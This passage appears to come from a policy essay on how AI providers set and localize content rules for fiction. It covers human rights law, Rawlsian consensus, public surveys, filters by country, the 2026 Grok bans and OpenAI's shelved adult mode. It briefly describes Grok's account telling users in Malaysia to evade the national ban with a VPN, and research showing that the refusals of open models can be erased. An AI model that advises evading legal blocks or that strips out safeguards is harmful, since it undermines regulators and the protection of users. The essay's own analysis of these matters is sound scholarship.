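Holocaust denial is one of Douek's examples. In 1996 the UN Human Rights Committee found that France had not violated the Covenant by convicting Robert Faurisson, the denier whom Dieudonné later brought on stage. In 2011 the same Committee wrote that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant. Facebook allowed Holocaust denial for years and could have cited the 2011 statement, but it gave way to public pressure and banned such posts in October 2020. Douek raises three questions that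 the law does not clearly settle: whether the ban breached human rights standards, whether a smaller site would have had more freedom to choose, and whether Europe's history should count.

The Covenant offers even less help with sexual content. Douek notes that it would protect most nudity and obscenity from state restriction, but that a social network required to carry it all would become a different kind of service. Facebook removed 35.7 million items of adult nudity in three months of 2020. The Covenant allows limits that protect public morals, but staff in California are badly placed to judge the morals of people elsewhere. Douek cites a woman in India who reported a photograph of herself in a swimming pool with a man. Both were fully clothed, but somebody had sent the picture to her family and employer to harass her.

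Regional human rights treaties also conflict, for example over software that blocks posts before anyone sees them. The European Union's highest court has accepted such filters in some cases, while the American Convention on Human Rights forbids censorship before publication. *Why International Human Rights Law Cannot Replace Content Moderation* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) presents researcher Brenda Dvoskin's argument that Article 19 is compatible with both positions. The disagreement matters for AI models because a model that refuses a request always acts before publication.

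Douek also worries that companies adopt the language of human rights because it requires so little of them. Researchers who watched Facebook's staff write rules did not see them refer to any specific human rights norm. Every large system also makes mistakes, so a company has to decide which ones it would rather make. It can set a model to refuse more innocent chapters or to write more propaganda, but human rights law, which developed through individual cases, offers little guidance on that choice.

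Douek still regards human rights law as the "least-worst option", because no other body of rules has a better claim to apply everywhere. Even where human rights law does not dictate an answer, it gives companies and their critics a common vocabulary and obliges a company to explain itself. In a 2019 report that Douek quotes, Kaye likewise said that a company whose rules differ from international standards should explain the difference in advance.

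For the four novelists, the law is more useful than Douek's examples suggest. It clearly counts against a ban on the satire. It gives no reason to refuse an ordinary battle scene, and under the Rabat factors an extremist monologue in a novel falls well short of incitement. The love scene is the hard case, because a state would struggle to justify banning it, but it is unclear whether a company may decline to write it because it prefers not to sell erotica.

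The general wording that lets so many governments accept the standard can also make rules vague in practice. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) drew on workshops with 33 people who work on content moderation in companies and civil society, and found that pursuing universal solutions produces vague policies centered on Western views.

### A minimum that differing moral views share

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls offered an explanation for lasting disagreement about such rules. He argued that free people who reason carefully and in good faith will still reach different conclusions about religion and the good life, because the evidence is mixed and their experiences lead them to weigh values differently. But they may agree on some political rules, each for their own reasons. A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist can all oppose slavery without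 agreeing on why it is wrong. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

Rawls extended the idea to relations between countries in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He argued that liberal peoples should tolerate "decent" ones, which are not liberal but are peaceful, consult their members and respect certain basic rights. His invented example was Kazanistan, where only Muslims may hold high office but other faiths can worship freely. He drew his short list of basic rights from Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, subject to some questions of interpretation. Freedom of expression is Article 19, so a decent people could restrict some art that liberal peoples allow. It could hardly execute a satirist, though, since the list includes liberty of conscience.

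Rawls was writing about foreign policy, and the analogy with a chatbot is loose because a permissive model available in Kazanistan does not coerce anyone in the way that sanctions do. His critics, including the philosopher Thomas Pogge, have also objected that he gives too much weight to peoples and too little to individuals. That objection would apply to a novelist in Kazanistan who disagrees with its rules on art.

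Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, brought these ideas to AI in "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020). He argued that because people hold different moral beliefs, designers should look for fair principles that those people could endorse on reflection, so that some don't impose their values on others. He saw this as the central task, rather than discovering the true morality and building it into machines. The paper considers an overlapping consensus, for which human rights are one candidate. It also considers voting and other methods of combining people's views, and Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be.

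Nobody has to give up their own beliefs to accept a shared minimum, which is a great advantage. However, it would contain very little. Nearly everyone would forbid sexual material involving children, but that rule does not help decide any of the four requests.

The result then depends on what the model does where people disagree. If it refuses only what everyone would forbid, it will write all four chapters, but if it writes only what everyone would permit, it will refuse the satire, the love scene and probably the monologue. In the second case, the shared minimum is hardly different from the strictest law anywhere.

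The veil of ignorance might break this tie. Imagine people choosing the rule on satire without knowing whether they will be the satirist, a believer who would hate the result, or a user in Lahore. Under a strict rule, the satirist doesn't get the chapter. A permissive rule does the believer little harm if the chapter stays in somebody else's private chat, but more if a product shows it to people who did not ask for it. The user in Lahore could lose everything and would at least want a warning. People choosing this way would probably let the model write the satire only on request, and would want special care in countries where it is dangerous. The result is uncertain, because Gabriel did not apply the test to fiction and a devout person might count the insult itself as a grave loss.

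### What people say they want

Asking users is the most direct way to find out what they would accept. Rules that affect people everywhere should arguably reflect what those people want, rather than what philosophers imagine they would choose.

In 2025 OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers by how well they followed OpenAI's Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025).

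That figure probably overstates the agreement. If OpenAI compared the answers in pairs, as its discussion of the study's limits suggests, random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so it may have favored popular answers regardless of the Model Spec.

The disagreements centered on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Fiction often involves the first two. One sample prompt that OpenAI released asks for "a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini" and permits explicit language, which is close to the novelist's love scene.

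After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes that came out of the exercise, deferred others and rejected the rest, either on principle or because they weren't feasible. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also said that public input was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in its order of authority. The participants were therefore advisers to OpenAI, which made the decisions. OpenAI says that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy.

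Much larger surveys have asked about free speech in general. Pew Research Center's *Free Expression Seen as Important Globally* (2025) draws on a 2024 survey of 40,494 adults outside the United States and on later surveys of Americans. Across 35 countries, a median of 59% said it is very important that people can say what they want without censorship.

Support for free speech falls when the questions become more specific. *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) uses surveys that YouGov and its partners carried out in 33 countries in October 2024 for The Future of Free Speech, the institute that also rated the AI companies' policies. Average support across eight questions ranged from 54% in Jordan to 88% in Norway. The Future of Free Speech (2025) reports lower and more divided support for allowing statements that offend minorities or the respondent's own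 religion. Since 2021, people in several countries, including Sweden and France, had become more willing to let the government prevent criticism of their religion.

People were stricter about AI. The institute's executive director writes in FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators* that fewer than half of people in every country supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Support for AI deepfakes of politicians (realistic fakes of their image or voice) was no higher than 38% in any country. In the United States it was 21.5%, according to the magazine Reason. In every country except Taiwan, a plurality or a majority wanted both governments and technology companies to regulate AI content.

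These results are more credible because they conflict with the views of the institute that paid for them. But they don't show that people want a model to refuse their own requests. People who are asked whether AI should be able to offend religion probably imagine somebody else using it, and perhaps imagine a social media post rather than a chapter of a novel.

People in different countries also disagree about which content is worst. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, severity ratings rose exponentially from the mildest content to the most severe, so people considered the worst content many times worse than content in the middle. But the order of the content varied significantly between countries. Jiang and colleagues conclude that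 their results challenge the use of one set of rules for everyone. The study concerned harmful content on social media, so it provides only indirect evidence about fiction.

### How an average can override every majority

Even if a provider knew everyone's exact preferences and set its default at the global average, most people in every country could still reject that default.

Suppose there are two countries of equal size, and a scale for love scenes from 0, where the model always refuses, to 10, where it writes anything an adult asks for. In the strict country, 70% of people want the rule set at 1 and 30% want it at 9. In the permissive country, the shares are reversed. The average across both countries is 5.

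| Group | Share of its country | Rule it wants | Distance from the average of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority in the strict country | 70% | 1 | 4 |
| Minority in the strict country | 30% | 9 | 4 |
| Majority in the permissive country | 70% | 9 | 4 |
| Minority in the permissive country | 30% | 1 | 4 |

Nobody in either country wants the average, a 5. If each country held a referendum between the average and its majority's preferred rule, the average would lose 70 to 30 in both. In practice, a 5 might be a love scene that ends before the sex, which would still be too explicit for people who object to such scenes and wouldn't give a novelist the full scene she needs.

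Compromise works well when people are dividing money, because half the sum is worth half as much, but a novelist may get nothing from half a love scene. The average may therefore not be a fair compromise, even if no group is further from it than any other.

A global yes-or-no vote can't go against the majority in every country at once. If more than half of all voters say yes, more than half must have said yes in at least one country. But the vote could override most national majorities, because countries differ in size. India and China together have about a third of the world's people, so a strong preference in those two could outweigh narrow majorities in dozens of smaller countries.

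If defaults follow majority opinion in each country, the same minority can lose in every country. In the survey, none of the 33 countries had a majority in favor of letting AI offend religion, so models following this rule would refuse religious satire in all of them, including those where it is lawful. Satirists are too small a minority to win a vote in any country, and the same could be true of readers of gay romance in many countries. Constitutions protect speech from majority votes partly for this reason. In the FIRE article, the director of The Future of Free Speech similarly argues that democracies are more than "megaphones for majorities".

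Providers can still use surveys and public input to learn which rules surprise people, which are unclear, and which subjects divide countries so sharply that no single default will work. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from its own exercise and suggests that future work could define several defaults reflecting different values. A provider that treats public opinion as evidence of this kind, within limits set by human rights, avoids the worst problems of averaging opinions, but it can't claim that the public chose its rules.

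### Whether users can go elsewhere

A provider might find the best possible rule and still lack the standing to impose it. Users' agreement to the terms is a weak basis for standing on its own, though companies often cite it and add that users who dislike the terms can leave. PACE, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, observes that social media terms are take-it-or-leave-it, and AI services' terms usually are too.

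Being able to switch to another model matters more, but only when the alternatives differ. Under the policies published so far, a novelist who can't get a love scene from Claude could try Grok, and Claude might write a monologue that OpenAI's model refused. Even a few providers can therefore give writers a real choice.

That choice disappears when the providers adopt the same restriction, and they have reasons to do so because they depend on the same payment companies and app stores and face many of the same laws. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so a few similar decisions could stop most writers from using those models to write about a subject. Irene Khan, who succeeded Kaye at the UN, raised a related concern in June 2026 about how few companies control access to information, according to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*.

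Leaving also has drawbacks. The permissive model may write worse prose, and a novelist may have months of drafts and notes in the service they want to leave. If the model is built into an employer's software, the employer chose it. Someone with suitable equipment and some technical skill can run a downloadable model instead, but many novelists have neither.

Several scholars cited by Douek think a company's duties should increase with its dominance or its influence on democracy. On this view, a small company that makes a writing assistant for churches may refuse satire without much explanation, but a provider whose model powers a large share of the world's writing software should give its users better reasons and a way to challenge its decisions.

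### Whether a refusal is censorship

Companies can also argue that refusing to write something is not censorship. A censor suppresses a work or punishes its author, but when a model refuses a novelist's request, the novelist can still write the chapter. A human ghostwriter may turn down a job for any reason, and few people would call that censorship. When Grok insulted Polish politicians in July 2025, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that "freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence", as Index on Censorship (2025) reports.

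Gawkowski's point holds for the machine, but a human asked for the text. In the FIRE article, the director of The Future of Free Speech argues that people keep their right to receive ideas when a machine generates the speech, especially as AI becomes part of search engines, email and word processors. The OSCE's *Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* (2025) also notes that generative AI can break down barriers of language and technical knowledge, so a refusal hinders someone writing a first novel in a second language more than it hinders an established author.

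The comparison with a ghostwriter holds only if other ghostwriters are available and the refusal is voluntary. China's standard on which questions a model must refuse is state censorship, even though companies carry it out. Douek uses the term "collateral censorship", from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, for cases in which a state pressures one party in order to control what another can say. A fine large enough to frighten a provider into refusing lawful fiction could have a similar effect in a democracy.

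A provider that refuses by its own choice to write a love scene, in a market where others will write it, is not a censor in any useful sense. Critics can still object that its rule is bad or was badly applied, and the provider does not answer either objection by denying that it is a censor.

### How a company could earn standing

Providers are not elected, so they have to earn acceptance through how they make and apply their rules. Kaye recommended that companies write rules clear enough for users to predict the result, publish examples of real decisions, consult the people affected and let users appeal. He thought consultation was particularly weak in the global South. He suggested that talking to indigenous groups in different regions could help a company judge art that shows nudity. Only one of the 29 non-government submissions to his own inquiry came from a company.

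Kaye's most ambitious proposal was an independent "social media council", modeled on the press councils that hear complaints against newspapers. A similar council for AI could hear from a novelist who thought a model had wrongly refused to help with a chapter, and its published decisions would show other writers which requests a model should refuse. It could not review every refusal, but it could take cases that raised a new question.

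Douek agrees that public reasoning makes a decision more worthy of acceptance, even when people still disagree about the result. But a company should not get credit for reasoning that nobody outside it can challenge. In 2020 Facebook created an Oversight Board, which included human rights experts, to review its content decisions. Douek considers the board promising but doubts that a body created by the company can fully make up for the company's lack of a public mandate. A council that included representatives of elected governments would have a stronger mandate, though those representatives would disagree on subjects such as religious satire, as their governments do.

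## Adapting the model to a country's law

A provider that gives everyone the same default still has to decide what to do about the novelist in Lahore, who could face a death sentence over a chapter that is lawful in Chicago. One answer is localization, which means changing a model's behavior for users in a particular country because of that country's law or culture. The work involved can range from disabling a button to building a separate model.

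### Five ways to change a model by country

The shallowest method is geoblocking, which relies on where the user's internet address is registered. It costs very little, and the provider can undo it in minutes. It identifies countries fairly well but controls content crudely. A provider can switch off separate features such as image editing or an adult mode, but not religious satire, which is not a separate feature in any chatbot. Geoblocking also fails when users hide their location with a VPN, and a visitor to Lahore whose American phone sends its data through the United States may appear to be there.

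A provider can instead insert an instruction when the user seems to be in Pakistan, telling the model not to write satire of Muhammad. This gives the model a few more words to process with each request, and the provider can rewrite the instruction on the day a law changes. An instruction in ordinary language can describe a narrow subject well, but the model has to interpret it, and it can affect unrelated answers. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a one-line instruction that named the user's location and found that models brought the location into answers that didn't need it. A novelist in Lahore, for example, might get Pakistani details in a chapter set somewhere else.

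Mentioning the law may also make a model more cautious in general. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested several small models on requests preceded by a reference to a supreme court. On sexual subjects in French, refusals by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 9 to 56 when the reference was added, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B hardly refused anything with or without it. The experiment did not test instructions to obey a country's law, and larger models may react differently. Still, a provider that adds such an instruction should check whether its model starts refusing lawful love scenes.

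A provider can also use a different filter in each country. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) built one for Taiwan by training an existing filter on 16,267 local examples. The training needed only one workstation with a single graphics processor, but the labeling was more demanding, because at least two people had to label each of about 2,900 preselected prompts. The new filter wrongly flagged about 2 in every thousand harmless prompts, compared with about 39 for the strongest practical alternative, a reduction of 94.9%. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the filter might do worse on unfamiliar material.

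The Taiwanese project also shows why a provider should not use language as a proxy for country. Chu and colleagues point out that a filter might need to treat the same prompt about same-sex marriage differently in Singapore and Taiwan, although people in both places speak Mandarin. Most filters are poorly suited to fiction because they only allow or block a text, so a filter blocks a whole chapter when a model could write the battle and soften one paragraph. A filter also applies its labelers' criteria. Because the Taiwanese labelers used general safety categories, a provider could not use their filter to determine what Taiwanese law forbids.

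The provider can also train its existing model on more examples, which can change its dialect, its tone and its judgment on subjects that no instruction mentions. This is far cheaper than building a new model, but the provider must test and run the extra version, and probably repeat the work whenever the main model changes. Habits learned in training are harder to inspect and remove than written instructions because they aren't stored in one place in the model, and they may affect answers that the law doesn't cover. Users can still sometimes prompt the model to act against them.

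A country can also have a separate national model, trained from the start on material and rules that its government accepts. This method gives the state the most influence over the result, but it is by far the most expensive, and few countries could build a model that matches the best ones. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) found that Chinese models followed China's content rules more closely than foreign models did in all six categories tested. The gap was widest on constitutional matters and "socialist core values". *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of DeepSeek, warns that moderation shaped by such rules can become "a potential tool of ideological enforcement". A national model doesn't serve its government's purpose if people prefer a better foreign one, and it serves foreign users poorly if it applies its home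 restrictions to them.

A filter combined with a short instruction is usually the best way to comply with a law that forbids one narrow subject. Training the model to comply is a poor choice if parliament may soon repeal the law.

### OpenAI's commitments of February 2026

OpenAI published its localization policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, on 6 February 2026. The policy starts with principles that apply to every deployment, including those OpenAI builds with governments. For example, OpenAI will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes.

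OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If OpenAI leaves something out because of a legal requirement, it will say so in each affected answer and give the type of information removed and the reason, but not the content itself. It will also mark anything it adds.

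The promise about facts and the promise about notices can conflict. If a government forbids any mention of a massacre by its army, an answer about that war that omits the massacre has a different balance of facts, even if a notice discloses the omission. The October 2025 Model Spec addresses this with an exception, stating that localization should never override OpenAI's firmer rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February text does not repeat that exception, but a notice about legally required omissions would be pointless without one.

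For fiction, the notice matters more than the promise about facts, since satire isn't meant to be a balanced account. The novelist in Lahore would learn from a notice that the refusal was due to Pakistani law rather than a company's taste. The notice might also be the first warning that the chapter is dangerous. But OpenAI's promise covers only its own consumer products, so a novelist using another company's writing app could get a refusal with no explanation.

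These are statements of intent, and there is little public evidence yet of how OpenAI applies them under pressure, with almost none from the European Union. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* records no orders from member states that year to act against illegal content or to provide information. That figure covers only one year and one law, in countries that seldom jail novelists for their work.

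### The version for the UAE government

On the day OpenAI published its commitments, the news site Semafor reported a much deeper kind of localization (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), on a version of ChatGPT for the country that would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would further train an existing model, because building a new one would cost too much.

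OpenAI officials told Semafor that this version was for the country's government. People in the UAE would still get the global ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to restrict it only where Emirati law prohibits content, and to show the user a message when it did. So the report does not show that OpenAI was giving the Emirati public a chatbot loyal to the monarchy. The claim about the political aim also comes from one unnamed source.

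The distinction matters because OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts covers direct consumer products and may not cover a version built for a government. A civil servant who asks for a speech in the government's voice loses little, but a pupil could lose more. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to work with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, for five years on supplying its models to Emirati schools, companies and public bodies. If pupils received the government's version, the distinction between the two products would mean much less.

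Albergotti also imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a public notice might tell a user who asks about gay rights that the request violates the law. That wording would be careless, because a ban on promotion may not make it illegal to ask a question. A better notice would say that the law limits the answer, without accusing the user.

### The Grok bans of January 2026

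The best-documented case of a provider changing a model country by country began in late December 2025, when users of X started asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed children. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January, and found the replies inadequate. On 9 January X limited image generation to paying users.

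Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. Ang (2026) reports in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* that the Indonesian minister wanted to protect "women, children and the larger community" from fake pornography. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, saw the first two bans as a sign that Southeast Asian states were moving from late to early adopters of AI regulation.

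On 14 January X announced two restrictions that were easy to confuse. The Record found it unclear how they fitted together. The likeliest reading, which *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* also adopts, depends on how the user makes the picture:

- X said it had stopped the Grok account from *editing* photographs of real people into revealing clothing. This applied to all users everywhere.
- X said it would geoblock the *generation* of new images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing. According to DW, this applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", and covered the Grok account and Grok inside X.

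Neither restriction, as worded, mentioned Grok's separate website and app. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) reports that when the Associated Press tried the tools the next morning, free users could still edit images through a button on X and on the separate website and app, so a user who met the new block could use one of those instead. A free account in California could also still generate images of people in bikinis.

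The national bans also failed to block all access. The Guardian reported that Grok's account on X was still replying to people in Malaysia days after the ban, and that one reply called the block "pretty lightweight" and suggested using a VPN or changing network settings.

All three countries restored access quickly. The Philippines lifted its ban on 21 January, after officials had checked xAI's safeguards. Malaysia met company representatives the same day and restored access by that weekend, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). ContentAsia says Indonesia had also restored access by then, but The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports a government statement, seen on 1 February, announcing the return. The later date is more credible because it comes from the ministry itself. Indonesia made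 access conditional on a written commitment from X and said it would keep checking. Malaysia did not say what measures X had taken, so outsiders could not judge whether the ban had achieved much.

The dispute has continued in the United States. The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that two Democratic state attorneys general sued Musk's companies in November 2026, arguing that the companies had avoided safeguards when designing and launching the chatbot.

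The episode is little guide to how a state would treat fiction. The photographs showed real people who had not consented, and protecting their rights gives a state a strong reason to act under the human rights test. The novelist's love scene involves two invented adults. Indonesia and Malaysia also have strict laws against pornography, and the Malaysian regulator complained of "obscene" and "indecent" images as well as non-consensual ones, so either country might object to the love scene on other grounds, but the bans don't establish that it would. They do show how fast a government can get changes from a provider by blocking the whole service, a blunter step than the removal of particular Grok posts that a Turkish court had ordered in 2025.

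### Twitter's withheld posts

Twitter, X's predecessor, had a more orderly method. In January 2012 it announced that it could hide a post or an account in one country and leave it visible elsewhere. Until then it could only remove a post for everyone. It first used this ability that October, when German police asked it to act against a banned neo-Nazi group in Hanover. Users in Germany saw a grey notice in place of the account. Twitter also sent the demands it received to a public archive. Users could change the country in their settings if Twitter had guessed it wrongly, which made the block easy to escape.

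The system worked less well for religious satire. In May 2014 Twitter hid several posts in Pakistan after a Pakistani official complained that they were blasphemous. It restored them in June, saying it had reviewed the requests again and the authorities had not supplied further information to support them.

A provider could copy the notice and the archive, but openness matters more for a model than it did for Twitter. People outside Pakistan could read the hidden posts and argue about whether Pakistan should have hidden them, whereas nobody can read a chapter that a model declined to write.

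### A procedure for a legal demand

A provider that waits for a demand before deciding how to handle one will probably do what Twitter did in 2014. In the following procedure, the provider examines a demand before acting on it.

1. *Identify the law.* The provider should ask for the demand in writing and find out who is making it, under what power, and whether the law binds the company or only its users. It should also read the exceptions. If a German official asked a provider to block Nazi slogans in novels, the provider could point out that the Criminal Code exempts art. A minister's angry phone call is not a law.

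2. *Apply the three-part test.* The provider asks whether the rule is clear, whether it serves one of the aims in the Covenant, and whether it is necessary and proportionate. Germany's ban on Nazi symbols has a good chance of passing, given its exceptions. Pakistan's Section 295-C fails. A company can follow a law that passes without much regret. It should follow one that fails only if it is compelled to, and should challenge the demand first if the country has courts that might listen.

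3. *Comply narrowly.* This means the fewest people, the smallest subject and the shallowest method that will work. A provider forced to obey Section 295-C could filter requests from Pakistan for satire of Muhammad. It need not block a history of the blasphemy laws, a satire of politicians, or anything at all in India. The restriction should have a review date, or it may outlive the law. Ireland abolished its blasphemy offence in 2020, and a filter written for it in 2019 would have had no purpose a year later.

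4. *Tell the user.* The notice should name the law in general terms and say that the company is restricting the answer because of it. The provider should also publish the demand where it legally can. If a government forbids even the notice, that counts heavily against complying.

5. *Withdraw if the price is too high.* A provider can withdraw one feature, one product or the whole service. It should consider this if a state demands false answers or the names of users who asked for forbidden material.

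The last step, leaving the country, does much of its harm to users. If a provider leaves Pakistan over satire, the novelist also loses help with every harmless chapter, and students and small businesses lose the model too. Leaving may not even keep the model out of the country. Alien Chat's operators in Shanghai, for example, were using a language model from outside China. People who do lose access may turn to a national model with stricter rules. A threat to leave carries the most weight when many people in the country rely on the service, but that is also when leaving would harm them most.

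The procedure does not cover every danger. Pakistani police can arrest a novelist without an order against the provider, which may never hear from them. Even with no legal demand to obey, the provider has reason to warn the user before its model writes the satire and to keep as few records of such requests as it can.

### Self-government and complicity

The best case for following local law is that people are entitled to govern themselves. Germans decided, with good reason, that their country should restrict Nazi propaganda. If a company in California overrode that decision because it preferred the First Amendment, it would be using a power that no German voter had given it. Strict laws can also have public support. In the 2024 survey described earlier, no country had a majority in favor of letting AI offend religion.

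This argument is strong in Germany or Denmark, where people can campaign against a law and courts can strike it down. It is weak in China, where a writer who campaigned against censorship might be censored for it. Pakistan is a harder case because it holds elections and its blasphemy law has wide support, but the law protects the majority's prophet and heavily burdens religious minorities who could never outvote its supporters. Self-government gives a majority a claim to make rules for the country, but not a claim to a foreign company's help in punishing people for their religion.

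Some concessions to such a government are much worse than others, though people who worry about complicity sometimes treat them all as equally bad. If a model declines to write the satire and gives the reason, the novelist can still write it. If the model presents the government's version of history as fact, it deceives people who may have no other source. If the provider hands over a list of users who asked for satire, some of them may go to prison. A provider can reasonably accept the first concession under compulsion and refuse the other two. It should decide this before it opens an office in the country, because the government could arrest staff there to make it change its mind.

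A serious objection is that even the first concession does damage. Once a provider has built a filter for one subject, it can easily add another at a government's request, and other governments will notice. Publishing a record of demands only partly meets this objection. But refusing every local law would mean refusing Germany's too. If the provider made an exception for Germany, it would have to explain to Pakistan why some countries' laws count and others' don't. It could base that explanation on the three-part test rather than on which governments it likes.

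Any rule based on place also has to account for people who travel or move abroad. An American novelist on a two-week trip to Lahore is subject to Pakistani law, so it makes sense to base both the restriction and the warning on current location. The full service should return when the novelist flies home. A provider that fixed the country when the account was opened would fail to warn the novelist in Lahore and would keep restricting a Pakistani who had moved to London years ago.

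A rule based on language would hurt emigrants most. Many people write Urdu in Britain, where the satire is legal, and some of them left Pakistan because of these laws. They may still face some risk, since Pakistan's Penal Code also applies to its citizens abroad, and an author who publishes in London may want to visit family in Karachi. That risk is a reason to offer information to someone who asks about it, but not to ask users their nationality, as the experts in the Yahoo case suggested, or to apply Pakistani law in London.

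Local dissidents have the most to gain from a national block that people can evade. A Pakistani writer who uses a VPN to reach the unrestricted model has probably already considered the danger. The provider could prevent this by refusing all VPN traffic or requiring an identity document, but collecting documents would give it a list of names that a prosecutor would want. The Australian judge who declined to make X hide posts worldwide accepted that some people would get round a national block. A provider can take the same view and do no more than the law requires. Some dissidents will avoid the problem by running a downloadable model on their own computers, where no provider can restrict the answers or record the questions.

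## Letting users and developers choose

A rule that a provider sets for a whole country treats everyone there alike. A novelist in Chicago who wants an explicit love scene gets the same model as a neighbor who never wants to see one. Letting each of them decide seems the obvious way to handle a difference in taste, though users can change only the rules that the provider is willing to relax. The way the choice is offered also determines who has the power to decide.

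### Who can change what

An adult setting is a switch that the provider builds and the user turns on. The provider decides what it unlocks and how users prove their age.

A developer can set rules for how the model behaves in its product. A company that sells a romance-writing tool could tell the model that its customers are adults working on novels, and that a scene should be as explicit as the manuscript around it. The novelist benefits from these rules but didn't write them and usually can't read them. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". That is a fair assumption when writers choose their own software, but not when their employer chooses it.

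A user can also save a written preference, such as "my books are dark, so don't soften the violence". This is the most precise form of choice because it can describe a single novel, but it has little authority. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, customization and personalization in ChatGPT can override only guidelines, the weakest defaults. A saved preference could therefore permit swearing but not lift the rule on erotica.

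Finally, some companies publish open-weight models, which anyone with suitable equipment can download and run privately. These private copies run without the provider's filters and age checks, and users can often remove the model's trained refusals too. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that erasing one pattern in a model's internal activity stopped most refusals in 13 open chat models. Removing the refusals also removes the provider's fixed rules, including the rule against sexual material involving minors.

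| Form of choice | Who decides | What it can change | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult setting | The provider designs it and an adult turns it on | Rules the provider has agreed to relax | All its other rules |
| House rules | The developer | Defaults for one product | The provider's fixed rules and usage policy |
| Written preference | The user | Style and the weaker defaults | The developer's and the provider's rules |
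| Open-weight model | Whoever runs it | Nearly everything | The law |

### OpenAI's adult mode

In its first Model Spec, in May 2024, OpenAI told its models not to write erotica by default, but said it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer such material in age-appropriate contexts. Users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with them that December, according to a news report carried by techyes. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists erotica and gore among the content that the February 2025 version allowed in appropriate contexts, but users still had no setting to turn such content on.

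In October 2025 Altman promised to allow erotica for verified adults by December, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". He said the company could now restrict explicit conversations by age. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world".

In December Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, moved the launch to early 2026 and said the company wanted to improve its age prediction first. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also debating whether to release the feature at all. In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the plan without setting a new date.

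The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons for the decision. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and reversing that was harder than engineers expected. Models trained on data that included sexual material also wrote about incest and bestiality, which engineers struggled to filter out. Some employees doubted that the feature suited the company's mission, and some investors saw too little profit in it to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

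OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed the feature, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. They feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

The advisers are concerned about a chatbot that talks sexually with its user. A tool that helps write a love scene between two invented people would need the same training and age check, but it would carry much less risk of users becoming attached to it. A provider could offer explicit prose in a manuscript editor and leave out sexual conversation.

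In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026). Meanwhile OpenAI had built a version without romantic language, which it applies automatically to every user it detects as under 18 (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Two months later the child safety group Common Sense Media tested this version and found that the promised guardrails did not work as described (Dupré, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026). The group reported failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026).

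### xAI's switch and Anthropic's rules for developers

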